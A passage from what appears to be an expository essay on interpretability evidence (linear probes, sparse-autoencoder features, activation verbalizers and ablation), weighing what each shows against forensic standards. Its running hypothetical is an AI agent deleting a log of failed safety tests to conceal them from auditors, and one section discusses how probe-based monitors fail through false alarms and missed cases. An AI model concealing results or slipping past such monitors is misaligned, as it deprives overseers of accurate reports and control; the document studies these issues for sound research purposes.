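The order of events also differs, because a stabbing leaves DNA on the knife, whereas an activation comes before the token it may influence. The activation could therefore have helped cause the deletion, but the employee's note could also have activated the feature and, separately, led the agent to delete the log. A delete command takes several tokens, so a feature that fires while the model is writing the file's name may be responding to the word "delete" that the model has just written. Measuring the activation before the command's first token avoids this problem.

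Because the activation is a possible cause, it is also easy to include the finding in the proposition. Gill and colleagues warn DNA experts against this mistake. "The feature's firing caused the deletion" and "the feature fired but had no effect" both already include the firing, so the firing can't support one over the other. Involvement claims should therefore concern information about concealment, with the firing as evidence for it.

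Labels are a more serious problem. A DNA laboratory compares its profile with a sample from a known person, but there is no reference sample of concealment. Researchers choose the label, and Joshi and colleagues point out that the choice depends on which texts are compared. If honesty and formality occur together in those texts, a formality feature can be mistaken for an honesty feature, so they recommend treating the label and the comparison texts as a unit. The feature that fired before the deletion might equally be labelled "confidential documents", which sounds much less like an accusation. The Forensic Science Regulator asks experts to use neutral language for the same reason, giving the example that "gripped" and "throttled" can convey different meanings to a court.

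An SAE also has many features, and researchers often notice one firing before they have a hypothesis. Suppose 50 features have suspicious labels such as "concealment", "sabotage" or "lying", and each fires independently on 1% of unrelated texts. The probability that at least one fires on a given unrelated text is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. If a researcher would have reported whichever one fired, the likelihood ratio is at most about 2.5, not 95. The Regulator distinguishes investigative opinions, which start from a finding and list possible explanations, from evaluative ones, which start from two stated propositions. Investigative opinions do not indicate how strong the evidence is. A feature that someone happened to notice during a deletion supports only an investigative opinion until researchers test it on new cases.

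At the offence level, criminal law has courts and legal definitions of crimes, but neither exists for the conduct of AI models. Gupta and colleagues observe that researchers often define the same psychological term differently, and that intention is especially hard to define because it involves goals, beliefs and what a system would have done in other circumstances. Someone has to choose a definition before the evidence can support or undermine a claim about conduct. In a system card, the developer who took the readings also chooses the definition and decides whether the model's conduct meets it.

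### Can presence stand apart from use?

A philosopher could object that presence claims are not a separate level because, by definition, a state represents concealment only if the system uses it as information about concealment. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets out three criteria that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept in some form. The activations must carry information about a property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition, but by the second criterion, information that no later layer uses is not a representation. Joshi and colleagues made a similar distinction when they graded published claims, counting "encodes" and "represents" as counterfactual claims and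 "is decodable from" as an associational one.

Some philosophers don't require information to be used for it to count as a representation. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a long tradition that explains representation in terms of carrying information, as smoke carries information about fire whether or not anyone sees it. On that view, a probe's success is directly relevant to whether a model represents something.

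But if presence doesn't depend on use at all, it may become trivial. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that a language model's activations contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence does. Computing activations from a sentence can't add information about the property, and under a mild assumption it doesn't lose any either. By the same reasoning, the agent's activations contain information about concealment whenever the text does, and so does the log file on the company's disk.

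The solution is to define presence relative to a named decoder. *Conditional probing* (2021) measures the information that a stated family of probes can use, which may be far less than the total. Harding's reason for doing this is that a single message is informative only relative to some way of decoding it. In Harding's framework, the information that one activation carries relative to a probe is the negative entropy of the probe's prediction. A probe that assigns concealment a probability of 99% gives −0.08 bits, close to the maximum of 0. Another probe that assigns it 50% for the same activation gives −1 bit, the minimum for a yes-or-no property. This measures the probe's certainty, not its accuracy, so researchers must check accuracy separately.

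A presence claim should name the method used to read out the information, as in "a linear probe trained on these texts detects concealment from layer 20 activations with 95% accuracy". For an SAE feature, the method is the SAE together with the activation threshold that counts as firing. Researchers can test a presence claim without knowing how later layers use the information.

An experiment in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) illustrates why the separation is useful. In one setting, a linear probe on the final layer's residual stream recovered the right answer on 74% of the trials where the model had chosen a wrong one, 37 times the chance rate. The model's output weights, applied to the same final-layer state, produced the wrong answer. Someone who defines representation as requiring use may deny that the model represented the right answer on those trials, but would still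 need a term for the information the probe recovered.

The choice of probe matters for claims at the next level up. Harding treats probes as stand-ins for the ways later layers might read an activation, and suggests preferring small, linear ones. If a large probe needs a complicated calculation to detect concealment, later layers may be unable to do the same calculation. Even a suitable probe only indicates where to look for causal involvement. In Tiwari and colleagues' truth-probe experiment, ablating features chosen with the help of activation statistics flipped nearly three times as many answers as ablating the features best aligned with the probe.

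To test for use, Harding would reduce the information that every plausible probe can extract about a property, leave information about other properties intact, and check that the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model completes "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1%. If removing information about whether the subject is singular makes the two equally likely, the model was using that information. If the model switches to "was" instead, it still treats the subject as singular, and the intervention has disturbed something else.

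Harding's criteria apply to a particular task, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this makes claims about representation much less general. Presence claims are similarly limited, because each holds for one decoder and one range of texts. This limitation matters for a theory of what models represent in general, but it matters little to someone investigating a single deletion.

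The same work rejects the misrepresentation criterion, though it is useful for interpreting false alarms. Suppose the concealment feature fires on a harmless file. The feature may have responded to a correlate of concealment, or the model may have misrepresented the file as secret, and the feature's reading is the same in both cases. Harding tests for misrepresentation by correcting the information in the activation and checking whether the output improves. Harding imagines the language model BERT wrongly labeling "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. If changing the activation so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun makes BERT more likely to accept the sentence, then BERT had misrepresented the word as a verb.

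## What probes and active features establish

Harding's tests, like most claims about what a model's activations contain, depend on probes that detect the right information. But a probe can be accurate, or an SAE feature can have a convincing label, for reasons unrelated to the concept it is named after.

### Training a probe

To build a concealment probe, researchers label a set of texts 1 if they concern concealment and 0 if they don't. They run the model on every text and store the activation h from a chosen layer and token. Then they fit a small classifier to part of the data and measure its accuracy on the rest, leaving the model itself unchanged. For a yes-or-no concept, a linear probe computes

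p = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

Here p is the probability the probe assigns to the concept, w holds one weight for each coordinate of the activation, and b shifts the threshold. Fitting means adjusting w and b until p is close to 1 for the texts labelled 1 and close to 0 for the others. For the tiny network whose first coordinate tracks concealment, w = (2, 0) and b = −3 give a probability of 95% for the activation (3, 1) and 5% for (0, 1).

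When there are more than two categories, the probe computes a score for each and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Some researchers use an MLP probe, which passes the activation through one or more hidden layers before classifying it. An MLP can detect patterns that no single direction captures, but it can also learn much more by itself.

Suppose the concealment probe is 95% accurate on new texts. It may be detecting something the model has computed about concealment. But the activation may mainly encode which words are in the text, in which case the probe is classifying texts by their words. Or the probe may be detecting a property that usually accompanies concealment.

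### When the probe learns the task itself

If an activation preserves the whole input, a large enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this capacity. They trained probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model, to assign each word one of 45 parts of speech. They then created a control task by randomly giving each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, which stayed the same in every sentence, so "dog" might be tagged 17 wherever it appeared. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe could reproduce them only by memorising each word's tag.

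A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The MLP with 1,000 hidden units was almost as accurate on meaningless tags, so its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is poor evidence that ELMo had sorted words into parts of speech. The linear probe was practically as accurate and much less able to memorise. Linear probes were 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but their selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second. The probes may have been more accurate on the first layer only because word identity is easier to read from it.

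*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* objects that the random tags are too unlike language. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. This is a fair criticism. Selectivity measures how well a probe could have memorised, so low selectivity doesn't show whether the probe did memorise or instead read the part of speech from the activation.

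Researchers still use control tasks, but now tailor them to particular rival explanations. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance. All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 on one model and 0.26 on another.

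Researchers could test the concealment probe in a similar way. They would shuffle the labels among the texts about deleting files, and separately among all the other texts, then train a control probe on the shuffled labels. The control probe could still learn that texts about deletion often have the label "concealment". If the real probe is more accurate than the control, the extra accuracy must come from something other than the topic of deletion.

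### Properties that the model's task does not require

Klein's restaurant reviews showed how a probe can pick up a correlate of the property it is supposed to measure. Even a probe that reads the right property may be reading information the model doesn't use.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that a probe can detect a property that was no use to the network in training. They used small networks that judged whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one set of networks on about 70,000 sentence pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They trained another set on an equally large sample with mixed tenses, then probed both sets for the tense of new sentences. For one type of network, the probe was 82.8% accurate after past-tense training and 82.9% accurate after mixed-tense training,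 compared with 50% by chance.

Most of this information came from the word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent individual words. The networks started with embeddings that other researchers had trained on general text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings instead, the accuracy for tense fell from 82% to 61%.

These networks predate today's language models, but the problem has probably grown since. A modern model learns to predict many kinds of text, and information about concealment helps it continue crime novels, privacy policies and stories about surprise parties. A concealment probe would probably work on the model's activations whether or not that information affects which files the model deletes.

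### How SAE features get their labels

An SAE can't memorise labels as a probe can, because researchers label its features only after training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used a typical procedure in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They had a language model describe what the texts that most strongly activated a feature had in common. They then gave the model that description and some texts with certain words marked, and asked which texts were marked where the feature had fired. A description scores highly if it helps the model tell correct marks from incorrect ones.

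Because the description is based on the strongest activations, it may fit weaker ones badly. If the concealment feature reaches 40 on its top texts, a value of 8.2 before a delete command may fall in a range that nobody examined when writing the description.

Heap and colleagues also applied the procedure to language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters after replacing the trained weights with random numbers. They trained SAEs on the randomized models' activations. The descriptions scored about as well as those for the trained versions in the larger models, but worse in the smaller ones.

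This can happen because a random network scrambles its input without destroying it. The word "Tuesday" still produces similar activations each time, so an SAE can find a feature that fires on it, and "the word Tuesday" will accurately describe that feature. When Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a word a new random embedding, the scores fell to near chance. They also found that features in later layers of trained models respond to a wider range of words, while in random networks they still respond to only one or a few.

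A high score therefore does not show that a feature reflects anything the model learned. A feature that fires on the word "hide" could easily get the label "concealment" and score well. Researchers could check whether it fires on texts about concealment that avoid the word and on texts about cow hides.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and restricted the SAE. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay within 37 degrees of a random starting direction. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test that edits facts by changing features. These features were not really random, because 37 degrees leaves plenty of room to learn in a space with thousands of dimensions. Still, the restriction barely changed the scores, which casts some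 doubt on the benchmarks.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations, each a sum of about 20 directions from a known list of 3,200. When some directions were much more common than others, all four SAE designs accounted for 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all among the most common. The fourth recovered 43%. If real models are similar, an SAE is most likely to miss concepts that are rare in ordinary text, which presumably include concealing test results from auditors.

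These results weaken the claim that a model has a concealment feature, meaning a unit it computes with, more than the claim that an activation held information about concealment. Even a random direction can carry such information. To support a presence claim, researchers need the feature's hit rate and false-alarm rate on suitable texts, and they can measure both without knowing whether the SAE has found units the model computes with.

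### Dictionaries of different sizes

The size of an SAE's dictionary also affects which features can fire. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. They then moved features one at a time from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Many features improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction of the activations, which showed that they carried information it lacked. Many others worsened the reconstruction because they duplicated information the smaller SAE already had.

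Larger dictionaries also contain features for combinations of concepts. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and shape, so a blue square activates two of them. A larger SAE might learn nine features, one for each coloured shape, so a blue square activates only one. Training favours these combined features because it penalises having many features active at once. When Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first, a feature for Einstein split into several, including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

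For the agent that deleted the log, the same activation could therefore produce the label "secrecy" with a small dictionary and "withholding documents from officials" with a larger one, while a third dictionary might have no relevant feature for it. The second label sounds more incriminating, but its extra detail may reflect only the size of the dictionary. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. A finding that appears with only one dictionary deserves less confidence.

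The absence of an active feature is even weaker evidence. Tiwari and colleagues used a probe that detects code written to pass visible tests without solving the problem. When they applied it to activations reconstructed by an SAE, only 26% of the probe's signal survived. The other 74% was in the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, so no feature could have captured it.

### Tools that describe activations in words

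An activation verbalizer is a language model that takes an activation as input and writes a description of it. Some verbalizers, called activation oracles, answer researchers' questions about the activation, such as whether the model that produced it represents the conversation as a test. Researchers train these oracles on activations from texts for which they already know the right answers.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes activations in text without needing questions or known answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built NLAs for several of Anthropic's Claude models. Each NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a short text z, and the reconstructor uses only that text to produce an activation ĥ(z). Training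 adjusts both copies to make the squared error ‖h − ĥ(z)‖² small, on the idea that a text good enough to rebuild the activation must contain much of the same information. Training for both copies starts with summaries written by another model, which helps keep the texts readable. The finished NLAs accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

This training does not require the sentences to be true. In one example, the source text gives Di'Jonn Grizzell as the real name behind the stage name Jonn Hart, while the NLA's output has Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) split the output of four publicly released NLAs into individual claims and had a language model check each against the source text. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported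 or contradicted. A language model given only the explanations could still answer questions about properties of the source text, such as topic and tense, with 79% to 86% accuracy, and could pick the true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

More training does not seem to reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Lek and colleagues trained NLAs on three open models and found that the rate rose as the reconstructions improved.

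An unsupported claim can still be right about the activation, because a model may infer things that the text does not state. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's explanations mentioned Russian long before the answer began, where the prompt gave no obvious hint of it. A check against the source text would probably mark those mentions as unsupported. But the model then answered in Russian, and Anthropic later found training examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers still in the original language. So the figures from Lek and colleagues probably overstate how often NLAs misdescribe activations, though the invented names are still errors.

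A verbalizer's answers can also come from its own training rather than from the activations it reads. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two methods older than NLAs. On a common benchmark, a model given only the input text averaged 64%, the same as the better of the two methods. They then trained a model on made-up facts about made-up people, and both methods scored zero when the verbalizers had not been trained on those facts. When only the verbalizer had been trained on them, it gave the made-up answers up to half the time.

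Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe several checks on NLA explanations:

- **Repetition.** Claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more often true, and broad themes are more reliable than names or quotations.
- **Deletion.** Removing a true claim from the text harms the reconstruction more than removing a false one. The difference shows up on average but is too noisy to settle individual claims.
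- **Other tools.** SAE features mostly agree with the explanations, although their labels are usually vaguer.
- **Editing.** When Claude was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the researchers changed the rabbit words in the explanation to mouse words, rebuilt the activation, and steered the model with the difference. This changed the rhyme about half the time.

They also checked whether explanations change as expected when the situation does. NLA explanations should mention being tested more often in safety and capability tests than in ordinary use. The explanations did so in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 tests, and in 7 of those 10, the model's own writing never mentioned being tested. Two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts also triggered the measure, but both were conversations about designing tests, so the information was present because of the topic.

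Activation oracles carry an extra risk because the question can suggest the answer. An oracle asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian may just guess. Oracles also don't indicate how sure they are. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways of estimating an oracle's confidence, using models that had learned a secret word. The best method was to list the possible words in advance and have the oracle score each one. This resembles the forensic practice of weighing a finding under stated alternatives, and it works only when researchers can list the alternatives.

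Two verbalizers may also describe the same activation differently. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an activation oracle and an NLA received the same activations, and their answers shared only a minority of concepts. A verbalizer's output is best treated as an interpretation of the activation, and each sentence in it as a presence claim that needs its own check.

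### Information in one place, influence in another

For the counting experiment in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang trained a vision transformer to count one to ten black shapes in an image, and it eventually made no mistakes. The model has one token for each image patch and a summary token from which it produces its answer. At each layer, they fitted linear probes for the count and patched tokens between images with different counts.

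| Token | Layers | Can a linear probe read the count? | Does patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Middle | Poorly | Yes |
| Object | Final | Yes, over 90% accuracy | No |
| Summary | Middle | Yes, over 90% accuracy | No |
| Summary | Final | Yes | Yes |

The most surprising result is for object tokens in the middle layers. Huang and Chang copied the token for a square from an image of a square and a rectangle into an image of the same square alone. The model's answer went from 1 to 2, even though the square was already in the second image. The copied token evidently held some information about the rest of the first image.

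This information was imprecise, as the probes had suggested. When the source image had three objects and the target had one, copying the token of the object the two images shared raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3.

Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that the model is moving information from the object tokens to the summary token in the middle layers. Patching the summary token there has no effect, because later layers keep adding to it. By the final layers the transfer is over, so what the object tokens contain no longer reaches the answer.

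The study used one small network, simple artificial images and 20 image pairs for patching. The low accuracy in the middle layers applies only to linear probes, and a more flexible probe might have found more.

### Splitting a truth probe into features

Tiwari and colleagues looked for the same gap inside a single probe. A linear probe's score depends on w·h, and an SAE rewrites h approximately as a sum of feature directions d₁, d₂ and so on, multiplied by their activations f₁, f₂ and so on. The score therefore splits into one contribution per feature:

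w·h ≈ f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + …

Features were ranked for the probe by the size of w·d, the change in the probe's score when a feature's activation rises by 1.

Shared features are those that ranked high both for the probe and for the model's output. The finding that they flipped 27% of answers, compared with 6% for probe-only features and 1% for random ones, comes from one run with 54 shared features. Across five runs with different random seeds and samples, using 23 shared features, the averages were 10.5%, 5.9% and 1.0%. The shared features still had the largest effect, but it was less than twice that of the probe-only features.

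The comparison also favours the shared features because Tiwari and colleagues chose them partly for their influence on the output. That choice does not fully explain the result, since removing the 16 features ranked highest on sensitivity alone flipped only 5.4% of answers, while removing 16 shared features flipped 12.1%. Sensitivity measures the effect of a small change in a feature's activation, and a feature that is barely active on these statements leaves little to remove. A larger disturbance to the model does not explain the result either, since removing the shared features took away 5.7% of the activation's length on average, compared with 13.9% for the 16 features best aligned with the probe.

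In one test, removing "truth" features from a model instructed to deceive flipped 90 of its answers. Of these, 86 went from "True" to "False", whether or not "False" was correct, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features seem to push the model towards answering "True", which is a narrower role than the label "truth" implies.

Removing the whole probe direction flipped 18% of answers, so the direction does affect them. But a feature can contribute a lot to the probe without contributing a lot to the answer. The evidence comes from one model, one layer and one SAE, with one-word answers, so the size of the gap between the two contributions is unknown in other settings.

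### Is detection enough for a monitor?

Someone who only wants an alarm may not care whether the directions a probe reads have any effect. The sleeper-agent probes that Barez and colleagues describe would be useful either way, because a person can read each flagged transcript and decide what happened.

This argument is sound as long as the correlation lasts. Suppose a probe used as a monitor fires on 95% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones, and an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. The monitor catches 9 or 10 of the harmful actions and raises about 100 false alarms, few enough for a small team to review. The company then assigns the agent to clean up old projects. If the probe also responds to talk of deleting files and fires on 40% of harmless deletions, a project of 10,000 actions, almost all of them harmless deletions, would produce about 4,000 false alarms, even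 though neither the probe nor the model has changed.

Missed cases are more dangerous because nobody sees them. On Klein's reviews, a probe for service that relied only on the comments about food would have been 90% accurate, because opinions of food and service agreed that often. On reviews where the two were unrelated, its accuracy would drop to 50%, no better than guessing.

Accuracy on familiar data can't show which probes will fail this way. Tiwari and colleagues fitted another type of truth probe several times, varying only the strength of the penalty on large weights. Every version was at least 98% accurate on its training data, but the most heavily penalised version shared only 4 of the 30 features that mattered most to the version with no penalty. Probes that rely on such different features may well disagree once conditions change.

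If a direction influences the behaviour, that gives some reason to expect the correlation between them to last, but doesn't guarantee it. A model may produce the same action through several mechanisms, and a monitor that reads one of them will miss the others. Conversely, a direction with no influence can be a dependable signal if it shares a stable cause with the behaviour. For example, if every harmful deletion follows an instruction to hide something, a probe that detects such instructions will work even if the model never uses the copy of the information that the probe reads.

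A monitor needs only a presence claim, not an involvement claim, but the presence claim must hold for the inputs the model will receive in use. Researchers can test this by collecting cases in which the likely correlates are absent or reversed. They would have to repeat the test whenever the model is used for different tasks and after any further training, because training can erase an unused copy of the information without changing what the model does.

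## What removing a representation shows

Unlike probing, ablation can support an involvement claim, because it tests whether the model behaves differently without the information. But every coordinate of an activation must hold some number, so researchers have to replace what they remove, and the result depends on the replacement.

### What to put in its place

Researchers often ablate a whole component, such as an attention head (one of several units in a layer that each bring in information from other positions). Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the average output over a reference set of texts, and resample ablation uses the output from another text chosen at random. Directional ablation removes only the part of an activation h that lies along one direction. For a direction v of length 1, the formula given earlier simplifies to

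h − (h·v)v

If h = (3, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the component of h along v is h·v = 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Subtracting 2.6v = (1.56, 2.08) from h leaves (1.44, −1.08), which has no component along v. For the mean or resample version, researchers then add back cv, where c is the average component along v or the component in another text, respectively.

Suppose v is a concealment direction, and the component of the model's activation h along v averages 2 across texts and is 1 for a randomly chosen text. Suppose also that the logit difference between deleting a file and keeping it is 2(h·v) − 3.

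| Replacement | New activation | Logit difference | Probability of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | 2.2 | 90% |
| Zero | (1.44, −1.08) | −3 | 5% |
| Mean | (2.64, 0.52) | 1 | 73% |
| Resample | (2.04, −0.28) | −1 | 27% |

The direction looks decisive under zero ablation and fairly minor under mean ablation. Zero is far from the average here, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a network. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. For a matched pair of true and false statements, +1 is the component's normal value, −1 is its value on the opposite statement, and 0 is the midpoint. The positions of zero and mean ablation on this scale depend on the data, so two experiments that both "ablate" a component may change it by very different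 amounts.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that a replacement does damage by deleting information about the input, and that it can also "spoof" later layers by making the input look like a different one or unlike anything in the training data. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that does the least damage. Since this constant also carries no information about the input, any extra damage from another uninformative replacement must come from spoofing.

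They tested this on GPT-2 Small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, replacing its output with the least damaging constant did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. So on this task, most of the damage that the usual methods measured for a typical component did not come from the loss of information.

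### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, brought ablation and probing together to test whether BERT uses the grammatical information that probes find in it. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from BERT's activations.
2. Remove the directions that the probe relies on from every activation.
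3. Train a new probe on what is left, remove its directions too, and repeat until a new probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the stripped activations to the part of BERT that predicts words and measure its accuracy.

Steps 1 to 3 are called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Removing any directions might harm the model, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. If removing those does as much damage, the experiment gives no evidence that BERT uses the property.

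The table shows their results for BERT's last layer, when the input included the word BERT had to predict. BERT's accuracy before any removal was 94%.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after random removal | Word accuracy after removing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech (45 types) | 585 | 89.5% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
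| Part of speech (12 types) | 264 | 92.3% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Probes could detect where phrases start and end, yet removing this information slightly improved BERT's predictions. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance to the task was only 0.085. Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, and the probe accuracies are hard to compare, because always guessing the most common label is right 86% of the time for named entities and 11% for grammatical relations. The phrase-boundary result is better evidence that a probe can detect information the model doesn't use, but it concerns only the last layer. When Elazar and colleagues hid the target word and removed phrase boundaries from BERT's middle layers,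 its predictions got worse.

After part-of-speech information was removed, BERT predicted "rotate" in place of "and", and "say" in place of "of". In a sample of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times after it. Losing track of parts of speech would produce this pattern, whereas general damage would not obviously do so.

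The size of the effects is less trustworthy. BERT's activations have 768 coordinates, so removing hundreds of directions leaves little behind. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer repeated the experiment for the first three properties in the table. This time, removing random directions did more damage than INLP for grammatical relations and for the 45 parts of speech, so INLP failed the control on both.

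They then tried mean projection, which removes one direction per category, the direction from the average activation of all other words to the average for that category. Removing 45 directions this way cut word accuracy from 94% to 65%, while removing 45 random directions left it at 94%. For grammatical relations, accuracy fell to 79%, compared with 7% in the original experiment. LEACE, a method that provably removes all linear information about a property, gave similar results with somewhat smaller drops. BERT does seem to use these properties, but much of the original drop in accuracy came from INLP itself.

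### Completeness and selectivity

An ideal ablation removes all of the target information and nothing else. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2025) calls the first requirement completeness and the second selectivity. (Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" for a different measure, which applies to probes.) Canby, Davies and colleagues measure completeness and selectivity with validation probes, trained on different data from the probes that guide the intervention.

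After a complete removal of a yes-or-no property, a validation probe should give it a probability of 50%. If the probe gives a probability p instead,

completeness = 1 − 2|p − 0.5|

If a probe still assigns concealment a probability of 0.8 after an ablation, that is 0.3 above the 0.5 that complete removal would give, so completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. Selectivity depends on how far the ablation shifts a probe for some other property, as a share of the largest possible shift. If the probability that the text concerns deleting files falls from 0.9 to 0.7, it has shifted by 0.2 out of a possible 0.9, so selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.9, or about 0.78.

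Canby and colleagues define reliability as the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is 0.53 here. The harmonic mean is low if either score is low. An ablation that changed nothing would have perfect selectivity, but its reliability would be close to zero if the probe had been confident beforehand.

Canby, Davies and colleagues tested several methods on BERT with sentences like "the boy with the keys [blank] the door". The target was whether the subject ("boy") is singular or plural, and the intervention was supposed to leave information about "keys" alone. With every method, a stronger intervention affected the target more thoroughly but also disturbed information about the other noun more. In a 2024 preprint of the paper, INLP has a completeness of 0.33 and a selectivity of 0.78 in the last layer. A nonlinear method that pushes activations towards the opposite value, so that "boy" registers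 as plural, scored 0.89 for completeness and 0.40 for selectivity.

In the paper's preprint, a linear method was the most reliable in the last few layers, but in the published version, nonlinear methods were almost always more reliable. Both versions report the tradeoff and find that more reliable interventions change BERT's behaviour more. A small effect may therefore reflect a weak intervention rather than an unimportant property.

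The preprint discusses a problem with completeness scores for removal. No English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural, so a validation probe is never trained on such a case, and its output for an activation stripped of number may not mean much. Switching the property to its other value avoids this problem. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports perfect completeness on some tests with a method of this kind, using larger models such as Llama-3-8B. Selectivity scores are limited because they cover only the other properties that researchers thought to check.

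### When behaviour changes for the wrong reason

Ablating the concealment direction might make the agent from the earlier example delete the log of failed safety tests less often. This could happen because the concealment direction overlaps with the direction for deleting files. If both have length 1 and their dot product is 0.6, removing the concealment direction also removes 0.6², or 36%, of any signal along the deletion direction. The agent might then keep the log because the ablation weakened its representation of the clean-up task. Researchers could check whether the ablated agent still deletes temporary files when asked.

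An ablation can also put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. Suppose the extent c along the concealment direction is between 1 and 5 on all ordinary texts, and the logit difference between deleting and keeping the file is

2 − 10 × max(0, 0.5 − c)

On ordinary texts the second term is zero, so the agent deletes the file with 88% probability whatever the value of c. Setting c to 0 activates the second term, and the probability falls to 5%. Zero ablation would suggest that concealment drives the deletion, even though concealment makes no difference on any text the agent would read. Mean ablation would correctly show no effect.

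Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call such cases "pernicious" because the intervention activates a hidden pathway and the result can still appear to confirm the hypothesis. They found that several common methods push activations outside their normal range. Some of these shifts are harmless, such as those along directions that later layers ignore, so a shift alone does not invalidate a result. Resample ablation keeps each replaced value realistic, but Li and Janson note that the new value may still conflict with the information left in other components.

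### When nothing changes

A failure to find an effect is at least as hard to interpret, partly because the removal may be incomplete. INLP removes only information that a linear probe can detect, and later layers may rebuild the property from what remains. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about the 12 parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual.

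A network may also hold more than one copy of the information, like the toy network whose first and third coordinates both carried its input. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) examines induction, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Ablating the five attention heads that seemed most responsible removed between 3.6% (in GPT-2 Large) and 63.7% of this ability, depending on the model.

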